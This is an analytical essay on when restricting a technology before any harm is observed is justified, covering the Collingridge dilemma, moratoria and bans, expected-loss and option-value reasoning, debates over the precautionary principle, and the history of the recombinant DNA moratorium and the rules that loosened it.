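# The Moral and Political Costs of Acting Early Against Speculative Technological Threats

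## What acting early means and what it can cost

Governments, research funders and scientists sometimes restrict a technology before anyone has seen it do harm. The usual reason is a problem of timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, engineers and lawmakers can change it cheaply, but they don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

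Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 people could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but they had no way to foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Now that the damage is plain, cars are hard to change. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help. On this view, people deciding about new technologies act under ignorance, which is worse than ordinary risk because they lack both the probabilities and a full list of what might happen. Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the arguments around it. They list other remedies from Collingridge's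 work, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding huge projects with long lead times.

A restriction is also a decision under ignorance, so Collingridge's test applies to it as much as to a power station. A one-year halt that lapses unless renewed is easier to correct than a treaty that every signatory must agree to amend. The dilemma is a reason both to act early and to keep early measures easy to undo.

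Critics have found the dilemma too stark. Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without forecasting how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts. Croy responds that prediction is a matter of degree. Someone looking at the electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than someone looking at the petrol car in 1908. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reaches a similar view in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, based on the record of environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants from combustion, and regulators can anticipate those harms. Parson finds the most trouble where the harm comes about in a new way, where the danger depends on how people respond to the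 technology, or where the capability is diffuse and hard to define.

A speculative threat is a harm with a plausible causal story but no observed case and no agreed probability. Such a threat can still be real. Early action means restricting a technology before anyone has observed the feared harm. Restricting something that turns out to be safe enough is a false positive, and failing to restrict something harmful is a false negative. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to settle which mistake to risk.

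Much of the current argument about early action concerns artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, separates AI risks with solid evidence, such as cyberattacks, from risks of future systems, where the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Only the second group is speculative in the sense above. The review also restates the timing problem as an "evidence dilemma". For Collingridge, the trouble with moving early is that nobody knows enough to justify it. The review adds that an early measure can itself do damage, because policymakers may entrench something that doesn't work.

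### Moratorium, funding stop, phase-out and ban

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could grant a debtor more time to pay. The drafters of a moratorium have to settle which activities it covers (its scope), who adopts it and who has to obey it (its actors), and what ends it (its termination conditions). It can end on a set date, after an outside event, or by a vote. A termination condition that the drafters state in advance is an exit criterion.

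The people who adopt a voluntary moratorium are usually the ones who follow it, as when biologists held back from certain genetic experiments in 1974. They have little besides persuasion to enforce it, whereas a government can impose a moratorium on others and back it with law.

A funding stop, in which a funder refuses to pay for a line of work, binds only those who need that funder's money. Climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate to offset warming, is an example. Herzog and Parson report that public funders had mostly stayed away from it, yet a few small experiments went ahead on private or unrestricted funds, some of them with their purpose concealed. The experiments taught researchers little and provoked a good deal of opposition.

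A phase-out lets use continue in decreasing amounts until a ban takes effect, often with exemptions for uses that have no substitute yet. A ban has no planned end, and its supporters think the activity is impermissible or too dangerous at any time. A moratorium leaves open whether the activity will later be banned, resumed freely or resumed under regulation.

These categories overlap in practice. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025), an article on proposals to restrict solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), says that a moratorium is effectively a ban if the conditions for lifting it are vague or impossibly demanding. It considers the proposed International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering an example. The academics behind the agreement say that its duration would stay open to political debate, but they don't specify how it could be lifted.

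People also disagree about the labels. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes a split among scientists who had signed a 2015 summit statement on human genome editing. Four of them later called for a global moratorium. Four others, including the biologists David Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, supported a temporary prohibition but objected to calling it a moratorium, a word that Baltimore associated with very firm rules. The label on a proposal, including a proposal to pause AI, is therefore a poor guide to what it would do, and readers can learn more from its exit criterion.

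A moratorium's purpose also affects how long it is likely to last. Herzog and Parson found that some moratoria buy time to assess a risk, some mark a position in a conflict of principle, and some help parties bargain. Research can end the kind that buys time, but it won't settle a dispute over whether anyone should do the activity at all. If supporters defend a moratorium on grounds of risk but oppose the activity on principle, the moratorium is likely to outlast any finding of safety.

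### The costs, and who bears them

Early action can go wrong in five main ways.

- **Forgone benefits** arise because people go without whatever good the technology would have done while the restriction lasted.
- **Overreach** arises because people who don't know where the danger lies draw the boundary wide, so that the restriction covers more, lasts longer or intrudes further than the threat justifies.
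- **Entrenchment** arises when laws, offices and interest groups form around a temporary restriction and keep it in place after its original reason has weakened.
- **Lost credibility** arises when the public hears a grave warning, sees no harm follow, and discounts the next warning from the same people.
- **Lost legitimacy** arises when a body stops something that others don't accept it has the right to stop, or decides without hearing those who will lose by it.

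Forgone benefits and overreach are moral costs because individual people bear them. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment that was safe all along is harmed, and a researcher whose harmless work the state forbids is wronged, even if nobody is worse off without the results. Lost credibility and lost legitimacy are political costs. They fall on institutions, and then on whoever next tries to protect the public and is ignored. Entrenchment is both a moral and a political cost, because it prolongs the losses of the people under restriction and opponents learn that "temporary" measures don't end, so they fight the next one from the start. Political costs can also lead to moral ones. If people ignore a true warning because an earlier one was false, some of them may die.

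Estimates of the forgone benefits are rough guesses. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at the research group AI Impacts. One concerns human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Another puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Korzekwa says parts of the analysis are very speculative. The geoengineering figure is at best an upper bound on what people have lost, because it assumes that a technique nobody has tried at scale would work and leaves out the damage it might do.

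The mechanism Korzekwa describes is more persuasive than the totals. The public blames regulators for approving something that goes badly, gives them little credit for approving something that goes well, and almost never holds them to account for keeping something good off the market. A regulator who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore delay approval. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes what looks like the opposite pull. Regulation usually arrives late because the benefits of innovation are concrete, immediate and private, while the harms are diffuse, delayed and shared.

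Once a technology is in use, its makers and customers know what they stand to lose, and they resist controls. Before it exists, no company has revenue from it to defend, and no patient knows that it would have saved them. This makes early control easy, but it also makes the harms of early control hard to see, because most of the people harmed never find out.

Restrictions can also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting them. Opponents of geoengineering experiments have argued that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, and Korzekwa replies that the evidence is missing because opponents blocked the research, even at small scale. Something similar happened more slowly with nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut construction costs by a steady fraction. After that, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new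 plants, builders learned less, and costs rose. The higher costs then became another reason not to build. Restrictions can become entrenched this way even when every official acts in good faith.

Evidence on the remaining costs is thinner at this general level. On overreach, the non-use agreement for solar geoengineering would cover patents and public research funding as well as deployment, and SRM360 expects a severe chilling effect on research if countries adopt it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, mentions early attempts to regulate activity in cyberspace as another example. On credibility, *The Science and Politics of Moratoria* warns scientists against repeating the misleading campaigns against nuclear power and advises them to back a moratorium only after structured analysis, but this advice doesn't show how much trust anyone lost.

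### Why the record is hard to read

Past cases of early action cannot easily settle these questions, because no one can observe a harm that was prevented. If a government restricts a technology and nothing bad follows, the restriction may have worked or the technology may have been safe, and observers would see the same outcome either way.

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident illustrates on a small scale how hard it is to judge protective measures, although it was an emergency and not a case of early action. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that projected radiation deaths among the public round to zero, while the evacuation killed roughly fifty old or ill people. Exposures stayed low partly because people left, and nobody can count the deaths the evacuation averted, so these figures alone don't show that it was a mistake.

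Parson calls nuclear power's safety record a remarkable success and credits layers of redundant protection, competent operators and a general agreement that the risks needed control. Korzekwa says that safety oversight multiplied the cost of building American plants by ten, and that some countries lost thousands of lives by doing without nuclear power. Both can be right, because Parson is describing accidents that didn't happen and Korzekwa is describing plants that were never built.

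*Paths Untaken* (2022), an article by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists many cases in which people held back a powerful technology, something many assume nobody can do for long. They include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to design. Maas argues that historians and the public overlook such cases because they remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed better than the projects that were dropped. People also explain restraint away afterwards, saying that the technology could never have worked and that its backers would have raced for it if they had seen a chance. The true number of cases may be higher still, since some decisions left no public record.

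Maas cautions that cost, redundancy and bureaucratic infighting ended many of the projects on the list, and that concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to have driven only a few. Several conditions that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long wait for any profitable product or one institution in charge of the whole field, are weak or absent in AI. The argument also addresses only whether restraint is possible, and leaves open what society loses by it. Those losses are hard to see in the historical record, because nobody measures the benefits of a machine that doesn't exist. Maas gives the example of English investors who left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. England went without the benefits, and few people have ever heard of the case.

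The cases that do survive were selected by people with a question to answer, and often with a view about the answer. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would have fallen on others. This is a sensible way to find out whether restraint ever happens, but it can't show how often people give in to temptation. Because the project looks for large temptations, it is also bound to find large forgone benefits. *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2018) starts from the claim that policymakers have often overreacted to new bioscience with "knee-jerk" bans and pauses, and then examines the history of such measures, so a pause that everyone now thinks wise would fit poorly among its cases.

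Herzog and Parson did more than most to avoid this. When they began, they found that most scholarship on moratoria described a single case and that no earlier study drew on more than two. They assembled twelve and published their rules for choosing them. A moratorium qualified if it had taken effect rather than only been proposed, dated from roughly the middle of the twentieth century or later, and had attracted significant debate and an adequate literature. These rules are reasonable, but they still favour controversial cases. They would exclude a restriction that was introduced quietly and lapsed without an argument, whether it worked or did damage.

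## How to decide before the evidence is in

Past cases don't show how often early action pays, so people who face a new speculative threat have to compare the two possible mistakes for themselves. The simplest way is to compare expected losses. Let p be the chance that a technology will cause harm, L the size of that harm, e the share of it that early action would prevent, and C the cost of acting. Early action is worthwhile if

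p × e × L > C

Suppose a chemical has a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, and a restriction would prevent half of it. The restriction saves $10 million on average, so a government should adopt it if it costs less than that, even without proof that the chemical is harmful. That cost has to include the forgone benefits of the chemical as well as enforcement. People also tend to forget to estimate how much of the damage a restriction would prevent. If it only pushes the work abroad or to private funders, it may prevent almost none, and then even a terrible threat doesn't justify it.

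The rule weighs losses in proportion to their size and probability. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100,000 people comes to one expected death, so the rule would justify spending only what a society normally spends to save one life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, thinks such a risk deserves much more attention. He notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. A decision maker who shares this attitude can give very large harms extra weight in L.

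The probability p is a bigger problem, because a speculative threat by definition has no agreed probability. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson coined the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainties as if they were odds in a casino, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A partial remedy is to work out how large p must be to justify the restriction. If restricting the chemical costs $5 million, p must be above 1%, so experts whose estimates range from 2% to 20% should all support the restriction. This doesn't help if some estimates are above 1% and others are below it.

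### The value of waiting to learn

The threshold rule treats the decision as final, but often people can wait and find out more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) worked out the value of waiting, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Suppose a government is deciding whether to log a rainforest. If it leaves the forest standing, it can still log next year, but if it logs now and later discovers that the forest was worth more intact, it can't put the trees back. Leaving the forest alone therefore has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument holds even if the government isn't averse to risk.

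Restrictions can be irreversible too, so this argument doesn't always favour pausing. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't benefit from it later, and a company can't easily recover money spent on pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary. The economist Charles Kolstad modelled an extreme form of entrenchment, in which governments can tighten emission controls but never loosen them. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) report in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that early precaution is no longer the best policy under that assumption.

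Gollier and colleagues also asked whether the prospect of better science is itself a reason to be more careful now. In their model, a society consumes a free but possibly toxic good in two periods. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the good is. The damage comes in the second period and grows with total consumption, minus some natural decay.

Better science has two opposite effects on how much the society should consume in the first period. The society will be able to adjust once it knows more, so it can expect to be better off later, which is a reason to consume more now. But its later consumption will also depend more on what the scientists find, and a prudent society responds to that uncertainty by consuming less now. Let v be the utility of consumption in the second period. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and prudence, which measures how strongly people save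 against uncertainty, is P = −v‴/v″. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, better science justifies more caution now only if P is at least 2A.

For the utility functions that economists use most, this means a coefficient of relative risk aversion of no more than 1. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100. If the coefficient is above 1, and the society can always correct its course later, the prospect of better science is a reason for less prevention now. Irreversible damage is a reason for more. In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut consumption in the first period from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when the society couldn't reverse the build-up. With a coefficient of 2, the overall effect could be either more or less consumption in the first period.

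These results concern how much difference the prospect of learning makes. They don't show that prevention is a mistake, and they undercut a common argument for delay, that everyone should wait because scientists will soon know more. Gollier and Treich conclude elsewhere that the general advice to stay more flexible as uncertainty grows has a weak economic basis.

### A pause in numbers

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. A technology is worth 40 and has a 5% chance of causing harm of 300. A one-year pause loses 4 and reveals whether the technology is harmful. Using the technology also reveals this within the year, but a harmful technology has a one-third chance of causing the harm by then. The table shows each loss relative to the best imaginable outcome, in which people get the full 40 and nobody is harmed.

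| Policy | Loss if safe | Average loss if harmful | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban permanently | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Proceed regardless | 0 | 300 | 15 |
| Proceed, and stop on proof of harm | 0 | 140 | 7 |
| Pause for a year, then decide | 4 | 44 | 6 |
| Pause, with a 10% chance that it becomes permanent if the technology is safe | 8 | 44 | 9.8 |

The 140 is a one-third chance of losing 300, plus the 40 that people give up when they stop using the technology. The pause is the best policy, but only by 1. Compared with proceeding regardless, finding out before anyone uses the technology would save 13, and finding out while people use it would save 8. Only the difference of 5 is due to the pause, which itself loses 4. The threshold rule gives the same answer. With p at 5%, e at one third and L at 300, the pause prevents an expected harm of 5, which is more than 4.

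Pausing is worse than proceeding and watching if the risk that a pause on a safe technology becomes permanent is above about 2.6%. Each percentage point of that risk adds 0.38 to the expected loss from pausing. At 10%, the expected loss is 9.8, still far below the 40 for a ban. An exit criterion that reliably ends the pause can therefore matter more than the result of the research.

The research also has to work. If the year of waiting reveals nothing, people have lost 4 and face the same decision as before, which brings the total expected loss to 11. Leaving entrenchment aside, the pause in this example is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of revealing the truth. The probability of harm must also be above 4%, because below that, proceeding and watching is better. With a 10% risk of entrenchment, that threshold rises to about 7.7%. In practice, decision makers can rarely estimate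 the probability of a speculative threat closely enough to tell 4% from 8%.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many governments have preferred the precautionary principle, which needs no such numbers. It comes in weak and strong versions. Under the weak version, lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to put off protective measures. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, limits this to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to measures that are cost-effective. A group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the stronger Wingspread Statement in 1998. It says that people should take precautions when an activity raises threats of harm, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

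Sunstein accepts the weak version but regards it as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before doing anything. Sunstein objects to a strong version that requires regulation of any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Long testing of new drugs protects people from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could make small water companies close, and their customers might then dig private wells whose water contains even more arsenic.

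On this account, people find the strong principle useful only because they ignore some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, fear new technologies more than familiar dangers, and assume that nature is benign.

Defenders of the principle think Sunstein has attacked an unusually crude version. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends shifting the burden of proof because it makes firms research the risks of their products. This is a good point when a firm can study its product safely in a laboratory, but a weaker one when the restriction prevents the only informative test.

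The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids Sunstein's objection by narrowing the principle to possible catastrophes. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used on its own, maximin favours a permanent ban in the worked example, because a ban loses at most 40, while a pause could lose 44 and the other policies could lose 300 or more. Yet the ban has the highest expected loss in the table. Gardiner would use maximin only when people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, when they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, when the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and when the threats are realistic. The example doesn't meet the first two conditions, because the probabilities are given and people would care about avoiding the loss of 40.

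The realism condition also answers an objection from Neil Manson, another philosopher, who has argued that for all anyone knows, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* compares this argument to the familiar reply to Pascal's wager that perhaps God punishes people who believe only to be on the safe side. The condition lets Gardiner dismiss such far-fetched dangers, but it doesn't help with the realistic dangers that some precautions carry. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, give the example of a democratic government whose ambitious climate policy provokes so much opposition that voters replace it with one that does nothing.

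Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap measure that is sure to prevent a catastrophe. The hard cases are those in which the measure is expensive or might do damage. For these Steel relies on proportionality, which has two parts:

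- **Consistency:** the reasoning that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. If a plausible risk of catastrophe is enough to justify a restriction, the restriction must not carry a plausible risk of catastrophe itself.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the cheaper ones.

Steel applies the consistency test to a carbon tax. Unchecked climate change could do severe harm to many millions of people, while an effective tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which Steel doesn't consider a catastrophe. The tax therefore passes. In the worked example, efficiency would rule out the ban, because the pause prevents the same harm while giving up less.

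Proportionality is a good answer to the charge that the principle forbids everything, but people applying it still have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticizes him for leaving this vague and offering no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The review also warns that the same harm could be counted two or three times, because Steel wants both scientists and regulators to be precautionary. If scientists lean towards finding a genetically modified crop harmful, and regulators then apply a cautious rule to their report, the result may be much stricter than either group intended.

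Steel also argues from history that delayed responses to emerging dangers have repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation at all, or mild measures such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is evidence that governments err more often by acting too late, but it probably overstates the difference because forgone benefits are hard to see in the historical record.

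### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that governments should try so hard to prevent speculative harms. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, while resilience means being able to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them.

Wildavsky thought anticipation worked well for dangers that people understand. For uncertain ones, a government has to guard against many possible harms, most of which will never happen, and this takes money and skill away from dealing with the harms that do happen. Wealth, scientific knowledge and good hospitals help against dangers that nobody predicted. Societies acquire these resources partly by trying new things, making small mistakes and correcting them. If regulators allow no trial until someone has shown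 that it won't go wrong, people lose both the technology's benefits and the knowledge they would have gained from its failures.

In the worked example, resilience corresponds to proceeding and stopping on proof of harm. This policy does better when warnings arrive early. If the chance that the harm happens within the year is one quarter instead of one third, its expected loss falls from 7 to 5.75, which is less than the loss of 6 from pausing. But the policy depends on people being able to recover. If the possible harm is 3,000 instead of 300, its expected loss rises from 7 to 52, while the loss from pausing stays at 6. Pausing would then be better even if the pause were certain to become permanent. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strong for harms that start small and can be detected early, but weak for harms that are sudden or irreparable.

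### Deaths from delay and deaths from harm

All these calculations treat a forgone benefit and a harm of the same size as equally bad. This is much more controversial when the losses are lives. Suppose a government holds back a drug for a year, and 1,000 patients die of a disease that the drug would have cured. People disagree about whether those patients have the same claim on the government as 1,000 people whom the drug would have poisoned.

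A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will say that a death from delay is as bad as a death from poisoning. The patient dies in either case, and the family grieves as much. People who find the poisonings worse may be showing the loss aversion that Sunstein describes, in which a change for the worse feels more serious than a missed improvement. Consequentialists can allow for differences in age, or for the public fear that a poisoning would cause, but they won't discount a death merely because delay caused it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence also counts deaths from delay.

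Many other philosophers think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, even if the results are the same. One of them, Stephen John, applies this idea to governments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, so a decision that leads to harm is worse than one that leads to an equal loss of benefits.

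Steel objects that governments also act when they regulate. If officials ban a chemical and the ban harms people, the officials have breached the stronger duty not to cause harm. Their reason for the ban, to protect the public from a company's product, falls under the weaker duty to do good. The distinction between the two duties, which was supposed to support regulation, could therefore count against it.

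The distinction between doing and allowing harm offers some defence of funding stops, but little defence of bans. A funder who declines to pay for research is withholding help, which most people regard as allowing harm. A government that bans a drug prevents a willing company from selling it to a patient who wants to take it. Most people would blame someone who held back a lifeguard, and a ban is more like that than like failing to dive in.

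The comparison with a lifeguard fails, though, if the rescue endangers other swimmers. The best reason for treating the two kinds of death differently is that a technology may impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Hansson criticises ordinary cost-benefit analysis for adding up gains and losses without asking who bears them or whether they chose to. The philosopher Simon Caney raises a similar objection about climate change, where the people who create the risk get almost all the benefits and poor countries suffer most of the harm. Someone who lives near a dangerous laboratory and gains nothing from its work has a complaint that a volunteer in a drug trial does not.

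This objection can also rule out too much. Steigleder and colleagues note that theories of risk based on individual rights tend to prohibit all imposition of risk, which would forbid much of ordinary life. And patients who would gladly accept a drug's dangers haven't consented to the delay. If the same people bear both risks, it makes sense to ask what they would choose. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying during the wait, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the treatment, would normally want the treatment now. A government can't justify making this person wait by appealing to the lack of consent, though it can make that appeal if the danger falls on neighbours, other countries or future generations, who would bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

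The weight given to harm that people didn't consent to can change the decision. Suppose harm to the people at risk in the worked example counts double because they never agreed to the risk. The expected loss from proceeding and watching rises from 7 to 12, while the expected loss from a pause with a 10% chance of becoming permanent stays at 9.8. The pause is now the better choice, although it was the worse one when all losses counted equally. Two governments could therefore accept every figure in the example and still disagree about whether to pause, because they weigh this harm differently.

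## Recombinant DNA and how a moratorium was loosened

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, although the experiments had hurt nobody. The pause lasted about seven months. Strict rules followed, and officials removed most of them starting at the end of 1978.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, mixes it with DNA from another species, and puts the repaired loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own. This gives researchers many copies of a gene to study, and sometimes the protein that the gene encodes. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health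 Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands.

Most researchers used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. People feared that *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread.

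### From one experiment to a general pause

The worry began with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use it to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to do the reverse, putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. She described the idea on a summer course in June 1971, and her teacher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack said, in essence, that Berg should use a bacterium that doesn't grow in the human gut.

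Berg was indignant at first, then asked colleagues and friends what they thought. Nobody had data showing a danger, but he couldn't be sure there was none. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Distillations podcast, includes a recording in which Berg says the risk would have been acceptable if nobody else had been exposed to it. He did not feel entitled to take it on behalf of the people working nearby, and shelved the experiment in late 1971.

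Shelving one experiment was a small sacrifice, but the technique soon became much easier. The first method needed six enzymes, and Mertz found a way to use only two. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a simple way to join plasmids and copy them in *E. coli*, and they had used it on genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers began phoning Berg to ask for materials, and some described alarming experiments whose dangers they hadn't considered. At a conference that June, scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

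The result was a public letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment:

- **Resistance and toxins:** building plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains lacked it. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
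- **Animal viruses:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. This condition was vague because it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. But the signatories also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which set a date for debating the deferral.

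The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the pause. It helped that the list of experiments was narrow, and the drafters kept it short partly so that others would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

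### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The decision was difficult because, as Fredrickson explains, the experiments they feared were also the ones that would eventually show whether the fear was justified.

Two kinds of containment let researchers restart most recombinant DNA work without first agreeing how dangerous it was. Physical containment meant cabinets, filters and airlocks. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment, which meant working with bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

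They still fought over the details. One panel put experiments on random fragments of mammalian DNA in its highest hazard class, to the dismay of researchers who would now have to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. On the third evening a law professor explained what might happen in court if an experiment hurt someone, which seems to have focused their attention. The next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the organisers' full statement. Among them were Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

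In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk with matching precautions. They kept a few on hold, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They deliberately made the rules strict at first, and wrote that scientists would need to raise or lower the assigned levels as they learned more.

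The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules almost at once. On 23 June 1976 the NIH (1976) released full guidelines, which bound its own laboratories and everyone working under its grants and contracts. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned most others physical (P) and biological (EK) containment levels.

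| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Normal practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for some procedures |
| P3 | Inward airflow through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
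| EK3 | EK2 bacteria that have also passed feeding tests in animals |

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The most important evidence concerned K-12 itself. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Two British scientists had presented some of this evidence at Asilomar, where they reported that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate had moved too fast for people to absorb it.

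Experience also suggested that the research was safe. In February 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a Distillations magazine article on his part in the controversy. This is good evidence against a common danger but poor evidence against a rare one. If each study had carried a 1% chance of visible harm, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 8%. If each had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would have been about 98%. A cancer that took decades to appear wouldn't have shown up at all. The Falmouth argument was stronger because it gave a reason why the feared epidemic could not start.

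Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, tested the original fear about tumour viruses more directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. If the bacteria could deliver a working virus, the mice should have become infected, but they did not.

The experiment covered one virus in one weakened host. It couldn't show what a bacterium with a toxin gene would do, whether hardier bacteria would behave the same way, or what might happen to people over many years. Critics also questioned how the NIH chose its tests. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes planners who worried that using known pathogens would make scientific sense but look bad politically, and says they wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". It also reports that some test animals developed tumours. The quotations give reason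 to doubt that the planners chose the hardest available test, but they don't show that K-12 was dangerous. The NIH had already relaxed the rules once before it publicly declared the research safe in 1979, so the first relaxation must have depended mostly on Falmouth and on experience.

That first relaxation came 18 months after the Falmouth workshop. The NIH published drafts of the new guidelines in 1977 and July 1978, sent the second to more than 2,500 people, and held a public hearing. The final guidelines of 22 December 1978 lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. They also enlarged the NIH's advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

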